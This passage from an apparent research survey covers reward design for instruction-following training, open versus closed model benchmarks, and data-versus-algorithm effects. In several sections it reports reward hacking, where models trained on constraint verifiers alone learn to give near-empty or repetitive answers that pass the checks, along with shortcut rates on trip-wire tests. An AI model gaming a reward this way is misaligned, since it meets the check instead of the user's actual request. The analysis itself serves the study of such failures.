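r + α, if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ(y) ≤ ℓ₁ and r > 0

0, if ℓ(y) > ℓ₁ or r = 0

with α set to 0.1. An answer below the range keeps its reward for the constraints but gets no bonus. An answer above it earns nothing, because text more predictable than the model's normal answer is probably repetitive. Where the two limits come out in the wrong order, no answer gets a bonus.

The table shows results on IFBench for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning.

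| Reward | All constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifiers plus likelihood, no limits | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

Each limit prevents a different failure. Without the lower one, the answers shrink, and without the upper one, they grow longer and worse.

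Across all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and quality slightly, to 4.59. Its gain in constraint satisfaction was a little over two fifths of the gain from training on verifiers alone. On AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, whose criteria cover content as well as form, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on verifiers alone did so in 14. This suggests that much of the larger gain on IFBench from verifiers alone was worth little to a user.

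A KL penalty is the usual way to keep a policy near its starting point, but a penalty strong enough to restore the small Qwen3's quality to 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at only 23.0%, less than a point above the starting model. Guo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not stop their model from taking shortcuts.

CALIF adds little computation. Before training, it needs two answers per prompt, and during training, it needs at most one extra pass through the reference policy for each answer. Replacing the likelihood bonus with one from a 30-billion-parameter judge produced answers that scored higher on quality (5.43 against 5.23 for Tülu 3) but met fewer constraints (26.9% against 29.8%). The quality comparison is biased towards the judge's bonus because the judge graded the training answers with the same prompt used in the evaluation.

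The method's weakness is that a likely answer need not be a good one. A fluent summary that gets the council's budget wrong may be as likely as a correct one. CALIF can keep the model from getting worse at answering requests, but it does little to improve the model's poor score of 4.59 out of 10.

### Content criteria in the reward

Goldstein and colleagues took a third approach with LIFT-Train, a set of training tasks built and scored like those in LIFT-Bench. The reward therefore depends on both checks of the text's form and judgments of whether it covers what it should.

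Goldstein and colleagues write that an answer with perfect formatting and no real content would score close to zero, but their formula seems less strict. A tenth of the score depends on the outline, and the rest is an average over constraints. Code can check some of these, such as keyword counts, while others have to be judged. If the two kinds were equally common, an answer that met all of the first and none of the second could still earn about half the reward. The formula does reward a document more for having the right content, which verifiers alone would not do.

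The same Qwen2.5-7B that had ended up writing 18-word answers was also trained on LIFT-Train, where its median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words throughout. None of its high-scoring answers had fewer than 30 words. Longer answers are expected because LIFT-Train asks for whole documents, but a version with short, IFTrain-style prompts also avoided the collapse. The table gives scores after 180 steps.

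| Test | Starting model (%) | IFTrain (%) | LIFT-Train (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train prevented the empty answers, but it taught the model almost nothing about IFBench's constraints. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, its advantage is small, and it improves on the starting model by less than a point. The evidence that it avoids harm is much stronger than the evidence that it teaches general instruction following.

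A judge model has to read each section during training, and it makes mistakes. In a check against human labels, Gemma-4-31b passed 45 of the 78 answers that people had marked as failing. Guo and colleagues use a stricter rule. A judge first works out what the user wanted, and the answer earns no reward unless it delivers that and meets every constraint. This roughly halved the rate of shortcuts on their trip-wire tests for them, from 14.53% to 7.60%.

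### The three rewards on one group of answers

The different rewards would treat the four council answers quite differently. Suppose the reward model scores the three real summaries above 7 and the empty answer below it, and only the real summaries fall within CALIF's range. For the content criteria, suppose a judge adds two questions to the four checks, whether the text summarises the report and whether a resident would understand it, and each of the six counts equally. The advantages are:

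| Answer | Verifiers only | Reward-model bonus | CALIF | Content criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary, no comma | +1.00 | +0.85 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Full summary, one comma (two of these) | −1.00 | +0.43 | −0.94 | 0 |
| "Budget. Budget. Summary." | +1.00 | −1.71 | +0.47 | −1.41 |

The reward-model bonus is so large that it also reinforces the summaries with commas, which may explain why training with it lost most of the gain on IFBench. CALIF still reinforces the empty answer in this group, though less than the good one, so it depends on the model also producing full summaries that meet the constraints. The content criteria rank the answers most sensibly here, but only if the judge answers both questions correctly.

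Developers can also leave the constraint reward unchanged and fix the problems it causes in a later stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) cites strict instruction following and human preferences as an example of goals that compete in training. NVIDIA trained the model on verifiable constraints first and ran RLHF later. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench after the first stage and 82.9% when finished, so the later training evidently did not undo the first stage. The finished model also scored 83.5% on Arena-Hard. These scores don't show how well the model answers a request that comes with constraints, because IFBench checks only the constraints and Arena-Hard tests general answers.

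### When a constraint conflicts with the request

A defender of these models could reply that some constraints rule out a good answer, so a loss of quality is what the user asked for. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* gives the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary almost certainly doesn't meet that condition. A tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice could include "the" and "add" only once each, and would probably have to leave out some of the steps.

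Strict contradictions are rarer than such examples suggest. *SEIF* (2026) describes a filter for training prompts that counts a conflict only when no possible answer could meet all the conditions, as when a prompt demands both one sentence and three paragraphs. A tight word limit is difficult but not a conflict by this definition. IFBench's developers also checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could fulfil the request or the constraint but not both.

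In many cases, meeting a constraint conflicts with answering the request well. *VCIFBench* includes requests for cooking instructions based on a video, which also had to contain a comparison or simile. Some models wrote clear steps but left out the simile, while others added figurative language that had little to do with the video. A prompt like this doesn't specify how much clarity the user would give up for a simile.

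Such losses look worse because Yoon and colleagues' judges are told to rate depth and creativity but aren't told about the constraint. A 60-word summary of the council report would lose marks for lacking detail even though the press officer asked for a short one. Some of the drop in quality among frontier models must come from this way of judging.

The constraints can't explain all of the loss in quality. Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts where a small model met the constraints both before and after training. On these prompts, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points after training on verifiers alone, even though the model's earlier answers show that better responses were possible under the same constraints. With CALIF, quality hardly changed. In one case, a user wanted a piece of code explained without any word appearing more than five times. Before training, the model gave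 a compliant explanation that scored 7, but afterwards it answered with the single word "config", which scored 1.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, ruled out conflicts in a different way. They took mathematics, question-answering and coding problems that a model had solved and turned features of its correct answer into constraints. If the answer had four sentences, the new prompt might require four sentences. With five such constraints added to each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the problems it had solved before, and GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3% of its own.

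Meeting the constraints did not require these losses, since the model had already written an answer that met them. Some of the loss also occurs without constraints. When Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to make them as long as the constrained versions, but added no constraints, six models lost between 2 and 7 points. Adding constraints lowered their scores by 9 to 14 points. Qi and colleagues call the effect of rewording negligible, but for most of the models it was about half as large as the effect of constraints. Their experiment shows that constraints can distract a model, but it does not show that IF-RLVR is the cause, because it did not compare models before and after that training.

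Comparing answers with and without a constraint can therefore rule out that a bad answer came from the model's inability to handle the request, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 9.33 does. But the comparison can't show how good an answer the constraint allowed. A reader can work that out for "exactly five numbers", because a full explanation can contain exactly five numbers. For the alphabetical summary, someone would have to write the best compliant sentence they could and have the judges score it too.

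## Whether closed models lead in instruction following

In 2023 and 2024, researchers generally found that closed models, above all GPT-4, followed instructions much better than open ones. But the models compared were rarely evenly matched. For example, LIMA, which lost to GPT-4 more often than not, was fine-tuned on only 1,000 demonstrations. GPT-4 also graded the open-ended answers on FollowBench, and may have favoured its own. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap.

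As of late 2026, open-weight models match the best closed ones at meeting constraints stated in a prompt. Results are mixed when an agent has to follow a long document. Closed models lead most clearly when the instructions leave much of the method unstated.

### Constraints stated in the prompt

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked xAI's closed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, while Grok 4.20 and the open-weight MiniMax-M3 tied for second with 82.9%. The test has 300 prompts, so Grok 4.3 led by about one prompt. All three models were released in the first half of 2026, so later and generally stronger models have either not been tested or not scored higher.

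MiniMax, a Chinese company, improved its score over three models. According to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, its MiniMax-M2 scored 72% in late 2025, well ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) reports 76% for the later M2.7 and 83% for M3.

IFBench scores differ far more among the closed models than between the best of them and MiniMax-M3. In May 2026, Ai2 reported 77% to 78% for three Gemini models and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, but only 54.3% to 58.6% for three Claude models. One of those Claude models, Opus 4.7, had the same score as Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' general index. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, did as well on IFBench as Gemini 3.1 Pro. IFBench therefore does not measure general ability, and closed models do not always score well on it.

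Results on LIFT-Bench are similar. The table shows average scores for eight of the 17 models that Goldstein and colleagues tested. In the flat tasks, constraints apply to the whole document.

| Model | Weights | Structured tasks | Flat tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
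| GLM-5.2 | open | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Open-weight models have the two highest overall scores, but this depends on the weighting. The overall score gives the two sets of flat tasks together as much weight as the eight structured sets together. If all ten sets counted equally, closed models still would not lead. Kimi K3 would score 0.93, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 would tie at 0.91.

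Again, the order has little to do with general ability. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on its general index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 beats both by a wide margin here. Some newer versions also score below the ones they replaced: GPT-5.6 Sol below GPT-5.5, GLM-5.3 below GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 5 (0.76) below Claude Opus 4.8.

### Long documents that an agent has to follow

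In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) tested models on work closer to how companies use agents. They work at Tessl, which runs a registry of skill files for agents. They collected about 500 of these files, generated about 1,000 tasks from them, and had 19 models attempt the tasks with and without the relevant file. A judge gave each attempt one score for completing the task and another for doing it the way the file prescribed. In one task, an agent had to repair a script that used an outdated command-line tool. The file prescribed the new tool's exact commands and prohibited logging in with a password-like token on the command line.

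When given the file, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 out of 100 for following it, and the open-weight GLM 5.1 scored 85.0. Three other open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, scored 57 to 60, as did the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Some of the models with low scores were able to do the work. Kimi K2.6 scored 92.0 for completing the tasks, against 97.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. Without the file, Kimi K2.6 matched the prescribed method about as well as GLM 5.1 did (48.7 and 51.2). With the file, GLM 5.1 gained 34 points and Kimi K2.6 gained only 11, so Kimi K2.6 seems to have worked largely as it would have without the file.

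The odd thing is how badly these scores agree with IFBench:

| Model | Weights | IFBench (%) | Following the skill file (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 54–59 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 54–59 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 73.9 | 79.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | open | 76 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | closed | 77.2 | 58.1 |

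The Claude models rank last on IFBench but first on the skill-file test. Someone who looked only at IFBench would conclude that MiniMax had overtaken Anthropic at instruction following, but MiniMax is far behind on the skill-file test.

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have helped the Claude models. Any such bias can't easily explain why GLM 5.1 did so much better than Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, because all three ran inside the same agent program, Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude was also far ahead of MiniMax on skill files in the coding-agent tests by Ding and colleagues, which used three judges.

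A test of newer models gives a similar result. For HANDBOOK.md, Surge AI built 65 simulated workplaces, each with a long company handbook that the agent must follow. One rule might be that an expense over $5,000 needs a manager's approval in a particular chat channel, which the agent has to remember many steps later. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, followed by two more Claude models, Grok 4.7 with 44.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 36.6%. No Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM or Qwen model is in the top six, though that doesn't show how far behind they are.

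### Instructions that leave the method open

*NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 closed and eight open-weight models on 56 brain-imaging analyses. Each analysis came in two versions. Both stated the goal, data and required outputs, and one added a protocol that named the tools, steps and settings to use. Code, rather than a judge model, compared the results with reference outputs.

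With the protocol, the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.994 and the best open-weight model scored 0.845, a gap of 0.149. Without it, the best closed score was 0.949 and the best open-weight score was 0.658, which widened the gap to 0.291. Removing the protocol lowered scores by an average of 0.09 for closed models and 0.38 for open-weight models. The drops were largest on analyses with many steps, where the three best open-weight models fell by 0.61.

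This result does not establish a large closed lead in instruction following, because the gap widened when Zhong and colleagues took instructions away. The open-weight models lacked the knowledge or planning to devise a method. The smaller gap, measured with the protocol supplied, is the better measure of instruction following, but it is also doubtful because each model attempted each version only once and the study included no Kimi or DeepSeek models. The largest open-weight model tested had 122 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 23 times as many.

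Larger open-weight models also do badly when they have to work out what a job requires. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests use realistic professional assignments. On the finance test, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 42.5%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest open-weight model, scores 17.0%. On the healthcare test, which deliberately omits exact instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48.3%, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 score about 4%.

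Closed models also lead on ComplexConstraints, where some constraints apply only under certain conditions and others have to be inferred from the context. The top three models in Surge AI's latest ranking are Gemini 4 models, which score 70.9% to 73.7%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 70.8%. Surge AI sells training data for this kind of task, so it has an interest in showing that models still need such data, but not in which models rank highest.

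A model can trail by many points and still be only a few months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 17.0% on the finance test, just below the 18.3% of Claude Fable 5, which came out about five months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in general ability by time. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

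By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, so the general lag has not obviously shrunk. The lag is shorter or absent for following stated constraints. Grok 4.20 had scored 82.9% on IFBench by May 11, 2026, four weeks before Artificial Analysis published its results for MiniMax-M3. On LIFT-Bench, no closed model tested has matched Kimi K3's overall score.

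### What makes the comparisons unreliable

Settings alone can change how the top models rank. Grok 4.3 leads IFBench with 83.3% at medium reasoning effort. In May, Ai2 reported 81.3% for the same model without stating the setting. The difference between those two scores is larger than the gap between first and third place. The output limit can also affect scores, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7 in Vasileva's test.

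The choice of models to compare matters at least as much. Some comparisons, such as NIBench, pit closed flagships against open-weight models small enough to run on a local machine, and these mostly measure the effect of size. Other comparisons can favor the open-weight model. On LIFT-Bench, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.72, while its closed GPT-5 nano scored 0.65.

Judges add errors of their own, and the one used for LIFT-Bench agreed only moderately with people. Changing the scoring rule can also reverse a result for the same answers. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) shows this in security work, a different skill from instruction following. On one part of the test, the median score under the original rule was 0.63 for open-weight models and 0.43 for closed ones. Under a new rule, the open-weight median stayed at 0.63 and the closed median rose to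 0.70.

Developers can also train for a particular test. IFBench's constraints are public, and training on similar ones can raise a model's score there without improving its score on AdvancedIF. Either MiniMax-M3's 82.9% or Grok's score could reflect such training. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight in its general index in September 2026 to prevent gaming.

The gap on that index also depends on which tests it includes. GPT-5.5 led MiniMax-M3 by 60 to 55 until June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder agent tasks and dropped IFBench, which it considered saturated. After the change, GPT-5.5 led by 55 to 44.

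Finally, a test of a closed model is a test of the whole service around it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that when models had to use tools and also return their answers in a fixed format, every open-weight model tested stopped calling tools completely, while the closed GPT-5.4-mini continued to call them. The paper traces the failure to the software running the open-weight models, which enforced the format by blocking any token that did not fit it, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the models themselves. OpenAI's service may enforce formats differently, but outsiders can't see how it does so, or whether a company adds its own system prompt before the user's text reaches the model.

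### The lead that is left to explain

Closed models do not generally lead open ones in meeting stated constraints. Developers' models do differ, but the differences do not follow the split between open and closed. Claude models are excellent with skill files and mediocre on IFBench, and MiniMax models are the reverse. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 have the same base model, according to Goldstein and colleagues, yet differ by 18 points on flat tasks. Such differences probably come from what each developer chose to train on or reward.

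Closed models still lead in a narrower area, agent work where the model has to apply a long policy or fill in what the instructions leave out. They seem to be months ahead, and GLM 5.1's result with skill files shows that an open-weight model can come close on part of this work. How much of the lead reflects instruction following is debatable, because an agent that misses an unstated requirement may have failed to understand what the user wanted or may not know the job well enough.

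## Whether a lead comes from data or algorithms

Comparing two finished models can't show whether data or the training algorithm made one better, because companies seldom change one thing at a time and rarely publish everything they changed.

### Crossing two datasets with two algorithms

An experiment that could separate the two causes needs one base model, two datasets and two algorithms. Researchers would train a copy of the base model with each of the four combinations and give all four copies the same test. Suppose the scores were:

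| | Ordinary algorithm | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 50 | 55 |
| Better data | 62 | 75 |

The better data alone adds 12 points and the better algorithm alone adds 5. Using both adds 25, which leaves 8 points unexplained:

75 − 62 − 55 + 50 = 8

Statisticians call this the interaction. It can't be attributed to the data or the algorithm alone, because it appears only when a developer has both the better dataset and the better algorithm. For example, the dataset might include hard prompts that only the better algorithm can learn from.

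With an interaction this large, two teams could draw different conclusions from the same four scores. A team that improves its data first gains 12 points from the data and then 13 from the algorithm. A team that starts with the algorithm gains 5 points from it and then 20 from the data. Splitting the interaction evenly credits the data with 16 points and the algorithm with 9, but the even split is only a convention.

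Interactions are also hard to measure, because the errors in all four scores add up. With 300 test prompts, as in IFBench, the interaction in this example would have a standard error of about 5.5 points if the four results were independent. An estimate of 8 points would be compatible with no interaction.

### Five datasets with DPO and PPO

Closed developers have not published such an experiment on their own data. The nearest equivalent, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses public preference datasets and an older open model. The researchers trained Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, on each of five datasets with both DPO and PPO. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples each. Their instruction-following score averages IFEval and two versions of the judge-scored AlpacaEval.

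| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.2 | 44.2 | – |
| HH-RLHF | 46.6 | 47.0 | +0.4 |
| StackExchange | 46.7 | 47.4 | +0.7 |
| Nectar | 48.4 | 47.4 | −1.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50.8 | 49.7 | −1.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 52.8 | 54.4 | +1.6 |

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. PPO beat DPO by an average of only 0.1 points, while the range between datasets was 6.2 points with DPO and 7.4 with PPO. Good preference data improves instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points, according to the paper's summary, but that figure compares the best dataset with no preference training, so the range between datasets is a fairer measure.

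Any two rows of the table form a small version of the crossed experiment. Switching from HH-RLHF with DPO to UltraFeedback with PPO adds 7.8 points, of which 6.2 come from the data, 0.4 from the algorithm and 1.2 from their interaction. If the starting dataset is Nectar instead, changing the algorithm alone lowers the score by a point, and the interaction rises to 2.6 points. The effect of PPO therefore depends on the data even in these small comparisons.

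The average of 0.1 also combines tests with different results. PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on the original AlpacaEval. If the three tests count equally, PPO must have done about three points worse than DPO on IFEval, the only one that checks constraints. That fits the later finding that reward models are bad at detecting constraints, since PPO relies on a reward model to score every new answer.

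### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Verifiers remove that weakness, and the algorithm made a bigger difference when they were used. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* trained two versions of Tülu 3 8B on the same prompts and constraints, one with DPO and one with GRPO, and used the same code to check which answers complied.

| Starting model | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, GRPO | IFBench, DPO | IFBench, GRPO |
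|---|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 76.9 | 85.8 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| After preference training | 79.7 | 89.7 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

Starting from the preference-trained model, GRPO beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval but only 1.3 on IFBench. The algorithm therefore seems to matter a lot for constraints the model was trained on and much less for unfamiliar ones. Under DPO, starting from the preference-trained model instead of the instruction-tuned one raised the IFBench score by 4.1 points, slightly more than the gain from switching the instruction-tuned model from DPO to GRPO.

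DPO and GRPO used the same prompts but different answers. Five other models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen-72B, generated the DPO pairs, while GRPO trained on answers that the model itself had just generated. Some of GRPO's lead may therefore come from the source of the answers rather than its formula.

The design also limited GRPO, because both runs used only prompts for which at least one of the five models had met every constraint, and these were mostly easy. Of the cases that models got completely right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five. In ordinary use, GRPO could also train on harder prompts, as long as the model sometimes succeeded on them.

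### Judges and verifiers in Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a family of fully open models led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of continuing training from one instruction-tuned checkpoint of their 8-billion-parameter model. They tried ordinary offline DPO and also online DPO, in which the current model wrote eight answers to each prompt and a judge model scored how well each answer served the request. The reinforcement learning stage used verifiers. The table includes Multi-IF, a version of IFEval with conversations in several languages.

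| Training after the instruction-tuned checkpoint | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched reinforcement learning on IFEval without any code to check constraints. This is surprising because checking constraints is where code has the clearest advantage over a judge.

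The comparison does not cleanly test judges against verifiers, because the runs used different prompts and only 80,000 of the 349,300 samples in the reinforcement learning mixture were for instruction following. The rest covered mathematics, code and other tasks. Apertus had also trained on IFEval's own types of constraint during instruction tuning, so the table provides little evidence about unfamiliar types.

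Xu and colleagues call online DPO and reinforcement learning complementary because using both gave the best scores. On IFEval, online DPO alone added 5.9 points and reinforcement learning alone added 5.6, but together they added 9.4, which is 2.1 less than the sum of their separate gains. On Multi-IF, the shortfall was 5.9 points. The two stages probably teach some of the same things, although scores near 90% also leave less room to improve.

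The results did not fully carry over to the 70-billion-parameter model. Online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so the team added offline DPO first. The model's answers averaged 253 tokens after reinforcement learning. The preference stage lengthened them to 495 and raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, but its IFEval score changed by less than a point.

Training on a model's own answers helped instruction following in Apertus, but PPO, which also trains on them, brought almost no benefit in the 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues. This is probably because the quality of the scoring differed. A model's fresh answers are only useful if the scoring can identify which of them follow the instruction. Apertus used a judge or verifiers for this, while the 2024 experiment used a reward model trained on general preferences.

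### When theory expects the algorithms to differ

DPO and RLHF aim at the same optimal policy, so a difference between them needs explanation. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, derive when one should beat the other. They assume a true reward r\* determines people's choices, and compare the policies by expected true reward minus the usual KL penalty. With unlimited data and perfect training, the result depends on what the two models can represent.

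| | Reward model can represent r\* | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF at least as good | Either may win |

If the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimizes the wrong target, and DPO avoids this by learning directly from the labels. This case is plausible because InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model only 6 billion. If the policy is too limited, RLHF still finds the best policy the model can represent, while DPO may find a worse one. When both models are limited in equivalent ways, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

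With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even if both models are capable enough. A reward may depend on only k of an answer's d possible features, just as compliance with a ban on commas depends on very little of the text. Shi and colleagues construct a case like this in which DPO's error after n comparisons is at least proportional to d/n. A reward model trained to rely on only a few features can reduce its error to roughly k log(d)/n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, these rates are 10,000/n and 92/n, so ignoring constants, DPO would need about a hundred times as many comparisons for the same error.

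Ordinary reward models are not trained to look for a few relevant features, so a hundredfold gap is unlikely in practice. But both errors shrink as n grows, so a developer with enough comparisons loses little by using the less efficient algorithm.

The quality of the data also has a larger effect under some algorithms than others. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if π_w is the distribution of chosen answers and π_l that of rejected ones, drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

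π_DPO(y|x) ∝ ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this reduces to π_w. The model then learns to imitate whoever wrote the chosen answers, so it writes no better than they do. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because the policy can discover answers that aren't in the dataset. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a mismatch between the training data and the model's own text harmed DPO more than PPO.

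In their experiments, improving the chosen answers consistently raised performance, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. This pattern seems to hold less well for constraints. Li and colleagues' results with altered constraints depended heavily on how they built the pairs, even though the same strong model supplied the chosen answers.

### The case for data

The classic study of copying a closed model's answers is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little or no progress on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. They concluded that better base models would do more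 to close the gap with ChatGPT than more imitation.

The study is better evidence against untargeted data than against data in general, although it is often read as the latter, because the models did improve on tasks that the imitation data covered well. Developers have since learned to build data for specific skills, and they now start from much stronger base models.

They also have better teacher models, many of them open-weight. For the constraint data in Apertus's instruction tuning, Xu and colleagues collected answers from models such as Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3-235B. They kept an answer only if it passed the code checks for its constraints and a judge found it coherent. They also generated 30,000 long conversations using models in three roles. A planner built a difficulty into the dialogue, such as an early instruction that the user later relies on without repeating it. A responder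 played the assistant, and an evaluator discarded conversations in which the responder failed to handle the difficulty.

In 2024, Ai2 released the data, code and checkpoints for Tülu 3 and reported better results than Meta's own post-trained versions of the same Llama 3.1 base models. Meta's private data was evidently not essential at that scale, although some of the answers in Tülu 3's training data came from GPT-4o. The released checkpoints also make it possible to measure the gain from each training stage. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* gives an IFEval score of 72.8% after instruction tuning. Preference training added 8.3 points and the last stage only 1.3.

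These steps don't separate the effect of data from the effect of algorithms, because each stage of Tülu 3 used new data as well as a new algorithm. They are useful because other researchers can replace one part and leave the rest alone, which nobody outside the companies can do with a leading closed model. TuluTalk changed the instruction-tuning mixture, and Peng and colleagues replaced the later stages with their own rewards.

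Closed developers may also have data that others can't easily get, such as data from experts. Training on Surge AI's expert-written prompts greatly improved a small model. But as with the 8 points from preference data, that experiment compared training with no training. It did not run the same algorithm on cheaper prompts.

Another source is the record of what users ask for and how they respond. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers to their own questions, gives some idea of its value. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, DPO on votes from 2023 raised the instruction-following score by 6.6 points, more than DPO on any other human-labelled dataset. But it also lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, perhaps because voters preferred answers that complied with harmful requests. A company with many users still has to work out which of their reactions to learn from.

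A third kind of data, tasks for post-training, is scarce for everyone. Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that pretraining had a free supply of documents, such as Wikipedia and the archived web, but post-training has nothing comparable because it needs tasks. An agent task requires a world to act in, an intent, a set of tools and a grader, and everyday work rarely leaves all four behind. Hall works at Open Athena, a non-profit that builds fully open models.

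Software comes closest, since programmers save old versions of their code and write tests for it. Even there, most of the raw material is unusable. SWE-bench, a programming test, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 projects and ended up with 2,294 tasks, or about one in 40. OpenAI later paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of these, and they flagged more than two thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. A later audit found faults in about a sixth of the 500 tasks OpenAI kept.

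This kind of scarcity fits the pattern of where closed models lead quite well. Anyone can add "no commas" to a public prompt and write the checking code in minutes, and open-weight models match closed ones on such constraints. A simulated workplace with a long handbook is much more expensive to build, and closed models are ahead on tasks of that kind. The pattern doesn't prove that data is the cause, because the same tasks are also expensive to train on.

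The data shortage affects fully open developers most. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how Open Athena trained a model called Snowball with public data and code, while other new laboratories bought closed datasets from brokers and hired large engineering teams. Open Athena estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Data is only one possible reason, since the other laboratories also built private training software and may have spent more on the base model.

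### Distillation between developers

If open-weight developers trained on closed models' answers, their strong results may partly reflect the closed models' data and algorithms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), and 13 million to MiniMax. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

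Anthropic lists the capabilities the companies sought, chiefly coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. The list doesn't include following constraints in a prompt. DeepSeek's alleged requests included grading answers against rubrics, which would have used Claude as a reward model. This kind of distillation transfers the teacher model's judgement as well as its writing.

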